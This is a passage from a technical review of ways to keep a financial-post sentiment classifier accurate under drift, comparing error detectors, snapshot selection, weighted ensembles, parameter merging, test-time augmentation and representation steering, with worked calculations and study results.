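These three figures are enough to work out the share of errors in the test set, which the paper does not give. Call it e. The detector flags 0.86e of the posts correctly and 0.20(1 − e) wrongly, so:

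0.86e / (0.86e + 0.20(1 − e)) = 0.23

This gives e = 0.065, so the classifier gets about 65 of 1,000 test posts wrong. The detector flags 56 of those 65 errors and 187 of the 935 correctly classified posts, for a total of 243, or about 24% of the test set.

Because there are only two labels, reversing every flagged one is possible, but it would lower accuracy from 93.5% to 80.4%. It would correct 56 wrong labels and make 187 correct ones wrong, raising the number of errors from 65 to 196.

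The regression has to be much more selective. If it corrects a share r of the 56 flagged errors and makes wrong a share s of the 187 flagged posts that were right, the net gain in correct posts is 56r − 187s. This is positive only if r is more than about 3.3 times s (187/56). For example, if the regression corrects a quarter of the flagged errors, or 14 posts, it lowers accuracy once it makes more than 14 of the 187 correct posts wrong, or about 7.5%.

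This target could be met. When all three snapshots agree on a correct label, a weighted average of their scores keeps that label, so most false flags may do no harm. Guo and colleagues consider recall on errors the most important measure of the detector and expect low precision because errors are rare. Their view is reasonable if the regression rarely changes correct labels, but they do not report how often it does. Out-of-sample F1 rose slightly for all three classifiers they tested, which suggests that the corrections outweighed the harm.

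Average F1 can also rise when accuracy does not, because it gives extra weight to the rare bearish posts. If combining versions fixes errors mostly on bearish posts and introduces new ones mostly on bullish posts, the break-even ratio for F1 is below 3.3.

An error detector needs precision as well as recall. FinBERT's detector finds 91% of errors, more than BERT's, but its precision is only 0.15. These figures and its recall of 0.81 on correctly classified posts imply that about 3.6% of the test posts are errors and that the detector flags about 22%. The break-even ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

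The ratio depends heavily on how many errors there are to find. The next table keeps BERT's two recall figures fixed and varies the error rate:

| Share of posts the classifier gets wrong | Share flagged | Share of flags that are errors | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22% | 12% | 7.5 |
| 6.5% | 24% | 23% | 3.3 |
| 13% | 29% | 39% | 1.6 |

Combining is therefore riskiest in calm months, when the current model is accurate and most flags are false alarms. The share of posts flagged barely differs between the rows, so an operator cannot use it to tell a calm month from a bad one.

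### The detector's test set is easier than deployment

The paper tests the detector on data labelled by the same rule as its training data, so the test set excludes every post that the later month's model got wrong. A deployed detector would have to handle those posts, because the later model needed to exclude them would not exist yet.

The gap is probably large. In a two-class task, every error counts against both classes, so the two F1 scores together determine the error rate. BERT's average out-of-sample scores of 92.1 and 59.5 imply that it misclassifies about 13% of next month's posts, twice the share in the detector's test set. The in-sample scores imply that a model misclassifies about 11.5% of posts from its own month, and the rule removes those posts. Together, these figures suggest that the classifier makes about 132 errors per 1,000 posts and that the test set keeps only about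 57 of them. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different sets of months.

The rate at which the detector flags the other 75 errors is unknown. If it flags 86% of them, as it does with the errors in its test set, the break-even ratio falls to about 1.5. If it flags only 20%, the same rate as for correct posts, the ratio is about 2.7. Either would be easier to reach than 3.3. But a model trained on the month in question also makes these 75 errors, so the March and April snapshots are unlikely to correct many of them, and the lower break-even ratio would probably help little.

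Sheng and Lu measured the effect of a similar filter by first testing their signals only on questions that the old model had answered correctly. On those questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence identified its new errors with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. On all the questions, AUC dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also picked out questions that both versions got wrong, where going back to the old version doesn't help. The StockTwits detector's two recall figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.83, so a confidence rule did about as well on a different task with a comparable filter.

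Comparing the two versions' outputs worked better on the full set. A measure of the difference between their answer probabilities reached an AUC of 0.67 to 0.77. The regression on snapshots already uses some of this information, because it seldom changes a label unless the snapshots disagree.

Filtering is less of a problem when it affects only the training data. Guérin and colleagues removed images that a network had misclassified before fitting the network's monitor. On test images that they had not filtered this way, the monitor's recall on errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and its precision stayed at 0.68.

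Sheng and Lu also tried the whole procedure, by sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. They report the share of new errors repaired and the net change in accuracy, from which the approximate counts follow:

| Update and test | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics | 12 | 16 | −0.3 points |
| Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, programming | 8 | 8 | 0.0 points |
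| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, programming | 5 | 2 | +1.8 points |

The only gain was on a test of 164 problems, and the researchers chose the signals after seeing the results. Their setting is harsher than StockTwits in one respect, because the old model's prediction replaces the new model's entirely instead of contributing to a weighted sum. The new versions were also much better than the old ones, by 9 points in the first case. Monthly snapshots are probably closer in quality, so falling back on an older one should lose less accuracy.

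In the StockTwits study, Guo and colleagues do not report how well the system performs if it combines the three snapshots on every post, without a detector. If that worked as well, the operator could drop the detector and its complications.

### Signs that combining is not working

Combining cannot correct an error that all the snapshots share. If the weights are positive and add up to one, and there is no added constant, the combined label differs from the current model's only when at least one older snapshot disagrees with it. An operator can estimate the limit on any labelled month by calculating the share of the current model's errors that an older snapshot got right. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) defines this share for a pair of models as the "negative flip impact". In Sheng and Lu's counts for MMLU-Pro, it was between 11% and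 22% across five updates, so the old version would have corrected at most about a fifth of the new version's errors.

Combining more models does not necessarily raise accuracy by much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 language models answer legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Related models can agree even more often. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Snapshots from sequential fine-tuning are also built on one another, so they may share many errors too.

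An abrupt shift can make both stages fail at once. If the meaning of familiar posts changes, the detector's inputs stay the same and so do its flags, as with the label-free monitors that Solozobov tested. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows this with a detector for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. When the researchers changed the relation between inputs and labels but not the inputs themselves, accuracy collapsed while the detector's score stayed at its usual level.

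Detectors can also miss changes in the inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested several detectors on models that classify program code. Under one shift that sharply reduced performance, every detector had an AUC below 0.59. A sudden fall in out-of-sample F1 with no change in the number of flags may therefore mean that the detector has missed a shift, but the operator needs fresh labels to measure F1.

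Weights can also become outdated. The right balance between a one-month-old model and a three-month-old one depends on how fast the market is changing, and the study's weights reflect the period before July 2015. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on combining forecasts, reports that a plain average often beats more sophisticated weighting, partly because estimating weights introduces errors. With three weights and thousands of posts, sampling error should be small here, but the posts come from only fifteen months, which may not resemble later ones. A simple check is to compare how the fitted weights and equal weights perform on each newly labelled month. If equal weights do better for several months in a row, the fitted ones are probably out of date.

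The last sign is that the detector flags too many posts. The detector for BERT already flags about a quarter of its test posts, and if its two recall figures stayed the same, doubling the error rate would add only about four percentage points. A jump to 40% is therefore more likely to mean that the detector is misclassifying the current model's vectors or that the posts have changed. To find which labels the system is making worse, the operator can label a sample of the flagged posts whose label the regression changed and count how many changes were right. In a two-class task, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so combining is lowering accuracy if fewer than half were right.

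## Selecting, weighting and merging earlier versions

Instead of combining a year of stored snapshots through an error detector and a regression, a firm can pick one snapshot for the whole of the next month, weight the votes of several by their recent accuracy, or average their parameters into a new model. These methods can leave the stored classifiers unchanged, but they differ in which labels they need and when, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside sentiment classification.

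### Selecting one snapshot

If June's posts resemble March's more than May's, the March model may classify them better than the current one. Lyu, Li and colleagues tested this idea in *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025) for AIOps, the use of machine learning to run large computer systems. Engineers there usually retrain at regular intervals and deploy the newest model. The older models are left unused, so choosing among them takes little extra work.

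The researchers compared four ways to choose, two of them in a basic and a revised version:

- **Performance in the last period.** Score the stored models on the latest labelled period and use the best one. The newest model trained on that period, so its score would be inflated, and the basic version leaves it out. The revised version uses the newest model whenever the second-newest comes top, on the assumption that newer is still better. For June, the firm would score the older models on May's posts. If April's model won, it would deploy May's; if March's won, it would deploy March's.
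- **Similarity of periods.** Find the past period whose inputs are closest to the new ones, then rank the models by their performance on it. The distance between two periods comes from finding, for each sample in one, the nearest sample in the other, and keeping the largest of these gaps. A single odd sample can therefore decide the result. The basic version ranks models that trained on the matching period below those that did not, and the revised version ignores the problem.
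- **Confidence.** Run every model on the new inputs and use the one with the highest average confidence.
- **Agreement.** Take a majority vote of all the models as a provisional label for each new input, and discard the inputs on which they all agree. Then estimate how reliable each model is, use those estimates to improve the provisional labels, and repeat until the estimates settle.

None of these rules needs labels from the new period. The last-period rule needs labels from the period just ended, and they must be available quickly. The similarity rule can work with older labels, and the confidence and agreement rules need none. But these last three rules need a batch of the new inputs before they can be applied, so a firm that classifies posts as they arrive would have to wait or start the month with a provisional choice.

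Each of these rules can fail under drift. The similarity rule compares only inputs, so it may treat two months of posts about Tesla as alike even though the name now indicates the opposite label. The confidence rule depends on confidence falling as errors rise, which barely happened in the test on Telegram posts. The agreement rule favours models that agree with the majority. If most snapshots predate a change in the market, the majority will be wrong on exactly the posts where the newest model has learned something new.

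A firm that keeps part of each month's posts out of training could score the May model on the held-out May posts. The May model would still have an unfair advantage over the older models, because only it was trained on other posts from that month.

#### The Google, Backblaze and Alibaba tests

Lyu and colleagues used three public datasets. Google's records cover 627,000 computing jobs over 28 days, and the task is to predict which jobs will fail (about 1% do). The storage company Backblaze publishes daily readings from its hard drives, which gave 41 million samples over 36 months, about 0.1% of them failures. Alibaba's records cover 701,000 jobs over eight weeks, of which 34.5% failed.

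In each case, the researchers trained the first model on the earlier half of the data and tested on the later half, one day, month or week at a time. After each test period, they trained another model on a sliding window of the same length. Neighbouring models therefore had nearly the same training data. On Google, they shared 13 of 14 days. The researchers repeated everything 100 times with different random seeds and measured AUC.

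They also scored an "oracle", which uses the true labels of the new period to pick the best stored model. It can't be deployed, but its score is the upper limit for selecting a single model. The table lists where the oracle and the selection rules did significantly better than always using the newest model.

| Data | Model type | Oracle better? | Rules that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Logistic regression | Yes | Last period (both versions), similarity (both), confidence |
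| | Neural network | Yes | Last period (basic), similarity (revised), confidence |
| | Decision tree | Yes | None |
| | Random forest | No | None |
| Backblaze | Logistic regression | Yes | Last period (both), similarity (both) |
| | Neural network | Yes | Similarity (revised) |
| | Decision tree | Yes | Last period (revised) |
| | Random forest | Yes | None |
| Alibaba | All four | No | None |

Selection beat periodic retraining in 14 of 72 comparisons, which covered six rules (counting versions of a rule separately) on twelve combinations of data and model. The revised similarity rule won most often, in four of its twelve comparisons, and the agreement rule never won. An operator has to choose a rule before knowing which one will work, so the wins are less useful than they look when listed together.

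Lyu and colleagues note that the revised last-period rule matched the oracle in some cases, such as the random forest on Google. But the random forest was the only Google model for which the oracle had no significant advantage over the newest model, so deploying the newest model would have done about as well. In most of the other Google and Backblaze cases, a gap to the oracle remained. No rule could be expected to close all of it, because the oracle chooses after seeing the scores. Even if 14 models were equally good, the highest of their 14 scores would be above average by luck.

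The results are less firm than the 100 runs make them look, because the runs vary the random seed but reuse the same 14 days, 18 months or 4 weeks of test data. A significant difference shows that the result doesn't depend on the seed, but not whether it would recur in other periods. The paper gives the sizes of the differences only in plots. The Alibaba tests had at most four stored models to choose from and showed no difference, which the researchers reasonably attribute to the short period.

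Logistic regression gained the most from selection and random forests gained nothing. A random forest already averages many decision trees, which may leave less for selection to add, though the study doesn't test this explanation. For the StockTwits classifiers, the larger worry is that selection applies to every post. The current BERT model labels about 87% of next month's posts correctly, and an earlier version that replaced it for the whole month could mislabel any of them.

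### Weighting votes by recent accuracy

Voting avoids the all-or-nothing choice. Researchers who work on data streams, where examples arrive continuously, have used it for more than twenty years, and Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026), in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, call ensembles the state of the art for classifying streams. Four well-known designs differ mainly in how they set the weights:

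- **SEA**, the Streaming Ensemble Algorithm, trains a classifier on each successive chunk of data and gives every member an equal vote. When the ensemble is full, a new classifier can take the place of a weak one.
- **Accuracy Weighted Ensemble** (AWE) also trains one classifier per chunk, but weights each member by its error on the newest chunk.
- **Dynamic Weighted Majority** (DWM) adjusts the weights after every labelled example.
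- **Learn++.NSE** keeps a classifier from every batch and weights each by its errors on all the batches since, with recent errors counting more.

#### One weight update in full

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, set out the AWE calculation. Once the newest chunk has labels, the operator measures each classifier's mean squared error on it:

MSE_i = average of (1 − p_i)²

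Here p_i is the probability that classifier i gave to the true label. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum for that post, and a probability of 0.3 adds 0.49.

The operator then works out the error of a classifier that has learned nothing except the class proportions, and so gives every post the same probabilities:

MSE_r = Σ_c p(c) × (1 − p(c))²

Each classifier's weight is the baseline's mean squared error minus its own, w_i = MSE_r − MSE_i. A classifier that does no better than the baseline is excluded from the vote.

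If 20% of the newest posts are bearish, the baseline error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The table lists invented errors for three snapshots on May posts that none of them trained on. Its last column shows the weights from a simpler rule, 1/MSE_i.

| Snapshot | Error on May posts | AWE weight | Share of the vote | Share under 1/MSE_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 0.100 | 0.060 | 63% | 43% |
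| April | 0.125 | 0.035 | 37% | 35% |
| March | 0.200 | −0.040 | 0% | 22% |

AWE's successor, the Accuracy Updated Ensemble, uses the simpler rule, with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. It also continues to train its better members on the newest chunk, so they stop being snapshots in the sense used here. AWE does not change its members after training them.

Subtracting a baseline makes AWE sensitive to the class mix. If half of the newest posts were bearish, the baseline error would be 0.25. The March version would then get a positive weight and 15% of the vote, even if all three errors stayed the same.

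#### Why old weights slow recovery

DWM bases its weights on a longer record of each classifier's predictions. In Khan and Sadaoui's description, it multiplies a classifier's weight by a fixed factor, typically 1.1, when the classifier is right and by another, typically 0.9, when it is wrong. These small changes compound. If the May and March snapshots start with equal weights, and May is right on 80 of 100 posts while March is right on 60, May's weight ends up about 55 times March's, because (1.1/0.9)²⁰ ≈ 55.

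Then the market turns, and the March version is right 80% of the time and the May version 60%. The weights take another 100 posts to become equal again, and until then the May version dominates the vote. Under this rule, recovery from an abrupt change takes longer after a longer calm stretch. Limiting how far apart the weights can drift would shorten the delay. DWM also removes members that do badly, which saves computing time but prevents them from returning when conditions suit them again.

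AWE calculates its weights afresh from each chunk, so they don't depend on earlier weights. But they are still one chunk late, and they are noisy if the chunk is small. If labels arrive monthly, an abrupt change on June 1 affects predictions for a month before the weights begin to adjust.

#### When old conditions return

Weighted votes are most useful when drift is recurrent, meaning that an earlier relation between inputs and labels comes back. Holiday shopping is a common example. Similarly, when a market starts falling again, a model version saved during the last fall may be accurate immediately, while the current model needs new labels and an update first.

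How much this is worth depends on how quickly a model could learn the old conditions again. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, make this precise. They divide a returning stretch into J batches whose labels arrive one batch late. Under certain conditions, the average gain in accuracy from recalling a stored model is, apart from a small term for the first batch:

gain = (1/J) × Σ_j max(0, a_stored − a_j), for j = 1 to J − 1

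Here a_stored is the stored model's accuracy, and a_j is the accuracy of a model that has relearned from j batches. Suppose the falling market lasts four weeks, the stored model scores 80%, and a relearned model would score 70%, 76% and 80% after one, two and three weeks of labels. The gain is (10 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3.5 points. The gain would be zero if one week of labels were enough to reach 80%.

Their own system, MICE, stores past data instead of past parameters. It uses TabPFN, which predicts from labelled rows given as input, without changing its parameters. MICE keeps up to twelve sets of old rows, compares them with windows of recent rows, and gives the most weight to the set or window that produced the best predictions on the last labelled batch. It uses only that batch because cumulative losses still reflect the old conditions after conditions change.

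The results fit the formula. On artificial streams, some relations took 50 rows to learn and others more than 1,000. In the hardest case, recall scored 8.6 points higher than a method that discards its old rows at each detected change, compared with a predicted gain of 10.4 points. On six standard test generators, where about 200 rows were enough, the gain was 0.1 points.

On 29 real streams, MICE averaged 83.8%, slightly better than the 83.3% for a plain window of the latest 1,000 rows. The gain was small in large part because the candidates were nearly equal, so the weights followed noise. MICE therefore blends the fast-changing vote with the plain window, based on how each performed over roughly the last ten batches. A version with fixed segments and no blending averaged 83.3%, no better than the plain window, and was 2.3 points below it on its worst stream. A longer window of 3,000 rows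 beat fixed-segment MICE on 21 of the 29 streams, though MICE had the higher average because of large gains on a few streams that changed sharply. An operator should therefore try a longer window of recent data before building a library of old models.

When each stored segment of 500 rows matched one stretch of stable conditions, recall gained 3.09 points over discarding old rows. Moving the true boundaries by 200 rows, so that segments mixed two sets of conditions, turned this gain into a loss of 3.67 points. Market conditions can change mid-month, so many monthly snapshots will have trained on a similar mixture. Sequential fine-tuning also leaves traces of every earlier month in each snapshot. A StockTwits snapshot is therefore probably a poorer record of past conditions than the stored rows in these tests.

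Many stream ensembles keep training, so their good reputation does not carry over directly to fixed snapshots. As Assis and colleagues describe, ADWIN Bagging resets its least accurate member when a detector reports drift, and Adaptive Random Forest starts training a replacement tree at the first warning. Both methods also train each member on a different random selection of examples so that the members make different mistakes, whereas monthly updates include no step designed to do this.

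The underlying classifier can matter more than the voting scheme. Learn++.NSE averaged 67.7% on Wu and colleagues' 29 real streams, far below the plain window with TabPFN. TabPFN is a modern pretrained model, while Learn++.NSE combines small models trained on the stream, so the comparison gives little information about the voting weights.

### Trained experts and robust weights

Newer methods learn which model to use for which input, or choose weights that should hold up when conditions change.

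Liu and colleagues, who measured the effect of time on review classifiers in four languages, also proposed a remedy called Mixture of Temporal Experts. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each labelled text from the past into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into as many groups as there are past periods.
2. A small network, the router, learns to send each text to the expert for its group. An expert here is an extra layer of the network with its own output layer.
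3. The expert also receives the difference between the text's vector and the centre of the group, as a measure of how unusual the text is.
4. The system takes a weighted average of the chosen experts' predictions.

Despite the name, the experts correspond to kinds of text, not periods. They are not saved model versions, and both the experts and the router train on labelled past data. The method needs no labels from the new period, but it does require retraining.

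Compared with a classifier trained on all the earlier reviews, average F1 on the most recent fifth of the reviews rose from 48.9 to 53.3 in English, 35.1 to 45.0 in French, 34.0 to 46.7 in German and 49.8 to 52.8 in Danish. On European legal documents in 23 languages, average F1 rose by between 6.8 and 20.8 points compared with a model trained on one period after another. The training documents were from 1958 to 2010 and the test documents from 2012 to 2016.

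AUC changed much less, by between −0.6 and +2.1 points on the legal documents and not at all on the Danish reviews. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the cut-off between labels, so much of the improvement may come from assigning rare labels more often. An operator could perhaps achieve that more easily by moving the cut-off.

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, leave the models alone and fit only the weights, using labelled data. Ordinary fitting picks the weights with the lowest error on past data. Their method accepts a slightly higher error τ in exchange for weights whose error grows slowly as the label proportions change. For weights w, it defines fragility as the smallest κ that satisfies, for every possible label mix q:

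error(w, q) ≤ τ + κ × KL(q ‖ q_ref)

q_ref is the label mix in the past data, and KL is the divergence Guo and colleagues used to measure token drift. The algorithm finds the worst label mix for the current weights, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that mix, and repeats.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose 20% of posts are bearish, and one set of weights has an error of 0.10 on bullish posts and 0.50 on bearish ones, while another has 0.15 and 0.35. The first set has the lower overall error on past data, at 0.18 against 0.19. If the bearish share doubles to 40%, the first set's error rises to 0.26 and the second's to 0.23.

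Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight language models from different developers. When they changed the test data to contain only the hardest class, their method scored 36.3% on film reviews with five sentiment levels, compared with 28.3% for ordinary fitting. On sorting questions by type, it scored 72.0%, compared with 67.1%. The difference was smaller under real drift, when the weights were fitted on HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested on headlines from 2016 to 2018. Their method classified 78.8% correctly, compared with 78.2% for the best single model and 78.1% for ordinary fitting. A gain of 0.6 points over a single model would rarely justify running eight.

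The method's guarantee covers label shift, but not a change in which class a cue like "Tesla" indicates. The models in the pool also differed more from each other than monthly snapshots of one classifier would, so weighting snapshots would make less difference.

### Averaging parameters

Voting requires running every member on each post. Merging the snapshots' parameters gives a single model that costs no more to run than the current one. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, write the merged parameters as:

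θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α_tθ_t

Here θ_i stands for all the parameters of the snapshot from period i, and the weights α_i are zero or more and add up to one. Equal weights give a plain average, and weights that shrink with age favour recent snapshots. Giving the current model a weight of one is the same as using it alone.

Averaging the versions' parameters can fail completely where averaging their predictions works. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by u and then by v. One version has u = 2 and v = 3, and another has u = −2 and v = −3. Both multiply the input by 6, so the average of their predictions is also 6 times the input. But averaging their parameters gives u = 0 and v = 0, so the merged network always outputs zero. Large networks have enormous numbers of such equivalent settings, and two training runs from different starting points generally end up in different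 ones.

Merging therefore requires snapshots that are close together in parameter space. If the second version had instead been a slight update of the first, with u = 2.2 and v = 3.1, averaging the parameters would have multiplied the input by 6.405, and averaging the predictions would have multiplied it by 6.41. Sequential fine-tuning keeps snapshots close because each starts from the one before. In Madaan and colleagues' language-modelling test, merging worked better on sequentially fine-tuned snapshots than on models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained network.

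#### The latest model is hard to beat

Madaan and colleagues asked whether anyone can use a series of past snapshots to build a model that does better on future data, without having seen any of that data. They tested three ways:

- **Averaging** merges the past snapshots.
- **Downscaling** multiplies all the parameters of the latest model by a number slightly below one. The idea is that parameters grow during repeated fine-tuning, which may make the model overconfident.
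- **Extrapolation** measures how the parameters changed between the last two snapshots and continues in the same direction. If a parameter went from 2.0 to 2.2, a full step would take it to 2.4.

The researchers set the weights and step sizes using only past data. They criticize some earlier work for tuning on the future test data, which makes such methods look better than they would be in deployment.

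Four of their datasets come from Wild-Time, a benchmark of natural drift: yearbook portraits, HuffPost headlines, titles of scientific papers to sort by subject, and satellite images to sort by land use. The table gives average accuracy, from five runs of each experiment, over the following ten years for the portraits, three for the headlines, and six for both the paper titles and the satellite images.

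| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Papers | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Averaging | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Downscaling | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Extrapolation | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
| Training on all past data | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |

**No method consistently beat the latest model.** Averaging lost 1.8 to 6.2 points, and extrapolation did even worse. Downscaling matched the latest model to within 0.02 points, which suggests that the tuned factor was so close to one that it changed almost nothing. The best of five training methods from other research beat the latest model only on the portraits, by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

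The last row supports the StockTwits finding that sequential fine-tuning does better on future data than pooling all the data. It did better on three of the four datasets here, although by only half a point on portraits.

The researchers also fine-tuned T5, a language model, on news articles month by month, at 70 million and 770 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that follows. Over the next twelve months, averaging and extrapolation again did worse than the latest model, while downscaling did slightly better. In a yearly version of the news summarization test, perplexity two years ahead was 7.59 with downscaling and 7.66 without it.

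Downscaling may improve perplexity but not accuracy because it mostly makes a model less confident in its answers. In the tiny network above, shrinking u and v moves every output closer to zero but never changes its sign. In deep networks, downscaling can change some labels, but a small reduction will leave most of them as they were. A firm that only needs to know whether a post is bullish or bearish would gain little.

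Extrapolation failed because the direction of change did not persist. Even when the researchers chose the step size using future data, the best step was often smaller than the full one and sometimes negative, meaning the model should have moved backwards. On StockTwits, for example, the parameters move between March and May toward associating "Tesla" with bullish posts, and extrapolating into June strengthens that association just as it stops holding.

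#### More favourable results from 2024

Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a sequence of 20 tasks drawn from 41 datasets. They tried many combinations of ways to start each round of training and ways to choose the model to deploy afterwards.

Merging models that had each started from the original network did poorly, with an overall score of 54.6%. Mixing in examples from earlier tasks during training raised the score to 58.2%, and giving more weight to recent models raised it to 58.9%. That was still just below ordinary sequential training with the same kind of mixing, at 59.1%. The best results came from a moving average, which the researchers updated after each task:

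new average = (1 − w) × old average + w × newest model

This average was both the deployed model and the starting point for the next round. It gave the best balance between learning new tasks and keeping old abilities, and its advantage over sequential training grew with model size. More elaborate merging methods gave almost no further improvement.

The two studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. Udandarao and colleagues scored models on all the tasks in the sequence, old and new, and on 22 other datasets that tested whether the models kept their original abilities. Averaging in older models helps here because the old tasks still count. Madaan and colleagues scored models only on later data, where knowledge of earlier years is useful only if it still applies. They also criticize the 2024 study for using curated datasets without strong drift over time.

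A firm classifying next month's posts is in the second situation and does not benefit from still being able to classify posts from 2014. The 2024 method also changes how each model trains, because every round starts from the average. Only the deployment part of the method could therefore be applied to existing snapshots.

#### What this means for combining predictions

Madaan and colleagues did not test averaging predictions, so their results do not refute it. The loss from merging could come from passing through bad regions of parameter space, as in the network that outputs zero. Averaging predictions avoids that problem.

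But the researchers suspect that averaging parameters did worse because older parameters brought in noise from conditions that no longer applied, and older predictions can carry the same noise. When snapshots lie very close together, averaging their parameters and averaging their predictions give nearly the same answers, as with 6.405 and 6.41. The two methods may well perform similarly on monthly snapshots from sequential fine-tuning.

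The StockTwits method does more to limit the damage old information can do. It uses only the three latest monthly snapshots, whereas the merged models could draw on many years of history, and it changes labels only on posts that the detector flags. A firm could test the effect of these choices by scoring four options on the same labelled month: the current model alone, the average of the last three snapshots' parameters, the average of their predictions on every post, and the average of their predictions on flagged posts only. If averaging parameters did as well as averaging predictions on every post, it would be the better choice of those two, since it runs the classifier once per post instead of three times.

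## Adjusting inputs, internal representations or outputs without earlier versions

A firm that overwrote its model every month has only the current version, so it cannot choose between versions, combine their votes or merge them. When the model classifies a post, the firm can still adjust the input text, the internal vectors or the output scores without changing the model's parameters.

### Averaging over altered copies of the text

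Test-time augmentation classifies several altered copies of a post and combines the predictions. It is common in image classification, where the copies are flipped or cropped versions of a picture. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, describe three steps:

1. Make a few altered copies of the text, for example by replacing words or paraphrasing.
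2. Run the classifier on the original and on every copy.
3. Average the probabilities, or take a majority vote, to get the final label.

Suppose a bearish post gets a bullish score of 0.55 because of one odd phrase, and four paraphrases get 0.40, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.50. The average of all five scores is 0.45, so the label changes to bearish. The paraphrases must keep the original's meaning, unlike a counterfactual training example, which reverses it.

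*Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation* (Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) reports results on CivilComments, a set of 448,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Using one altered copy of each comment made no significant difference to the classifier's 92.3% accuracy. Four copies with random word changes raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, and sixteen raised it by 0.8 to 1.0. The researchers tested significance on ten overlapping subsamples of one test set, which makes these gains look more certain than they are.

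The classifier did worse on the altered copies than on the originals. Averaging still helped because the copies that corrected an error tended to agree with one another (an overlap of 0.51), while new errors were more scattered (0.23). Some new errors remain after averaging, though. In image classification, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) found in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* that the method can make many correct predictions wrong even when overall accuracy rises.

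O'Brien and colleagues studied larger shifts by training BERT on one source of text and testing it on others. They used four altered copies of each text. The table gives accuracy on the shifted data.

| How the copies were made | Sentiment | Toxicity | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 52.1 | 53.9 | 88.6 |
| Inserting words | 51.7 | 53.1 | 88.9 |
| Replacing words | 51.4 | 52.7 | 88.8 |
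| Translating into German and back | 52.4 | 62.1 | 88.5 |
| Paraphrasing with a language model | 55.2 | 64.7 | 89.0 |
| Rewriting to resemble training examples | 57.2 | 61.1 | 89.7 |

The last method, in which a language model rewrites inputs to imitate sixteen unlabelled training texts, raised accuracy by 4.48 points on average. BERT scored 90.4% on sentiment in Amazon reviews, the source it was trained on, and lost 38 points on other sources. Rewriting recovered only about 5 of those points. These tests changed the source of the text rather than the month, so the gain under a month of drift could be much smaller.

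Having a language model write four copies of every post is expensive, so O'Brien and colleagues rewrote only the texts on which BERT was unsure, about 42% on average. This kept 4.3 of the 5.1 points gained on sentiment. But the same language model, used directly as a classifier, scored 71.8% on the shifted toxicity data, better than BERT with any kind of copy. It did worse than BERT with rewriting on the other two tasks, but it was a 7-billion-parameter model from the Llama 2 generation. An operator who will pay for a language model anyway should first test it as the classifier.

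Averaging predictions over paraphrases of a post can correct errors that depend on its wording. It does little to help with the June complaint about Tesla, because any faithful paraphrase still names the company. A rewrite that dropped the name would in effect mask it at inference.

### Steering the internal vectors

Language models fine-tuned on one period often represent texts from another period somewhat differently. Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, measure the average difference and use it to adjust each new text's internal vector. The calculation is short:

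v = average vector of texts from the new period − average vector of texts from the training period

h_adjusted = h + αv

Here h is the vector of the text being classified, v is the "steering vector", and α sets how far h moves along v. As an invented example with two-number vectors, suppose the average is (0.6, 0.2) for May and (0.4, 0.5) for June. Then v = (−0.2, 0.3), and with α = 1 a June post at (0.5, 0.1) moves to (0.3, 0.4).

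The firm needs only 100 to 200 unlabelled texts from the new period. It also needs texts from the training period, or just their average vector, which takes almost no space to store.

Shin and colleagues tested T5 models with 60 million parameters, each fine-tuned on a single period. **Steering raised accuracy by up to 19.2%**, but that is the best result among many pairs of training and test periods. The averages are more modest:

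| Task | No steering | Steering, true period known | Steering, period estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which conference published an AI paper | 83.8 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Political party of a tweet's writer | 69.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Which outlet published a news article | 78.5 | 79.0 | 79.3 |

These averages include tests on the model's own training period, where there is no drift to correct. Gains tended to be larger when the two periods were further apart, so a model that is only a month old may benefit less. In the last column, a small add-on model predicts each text's period. Its predictions were right less than half the time, but steering worked about as well as it did with the true dates.

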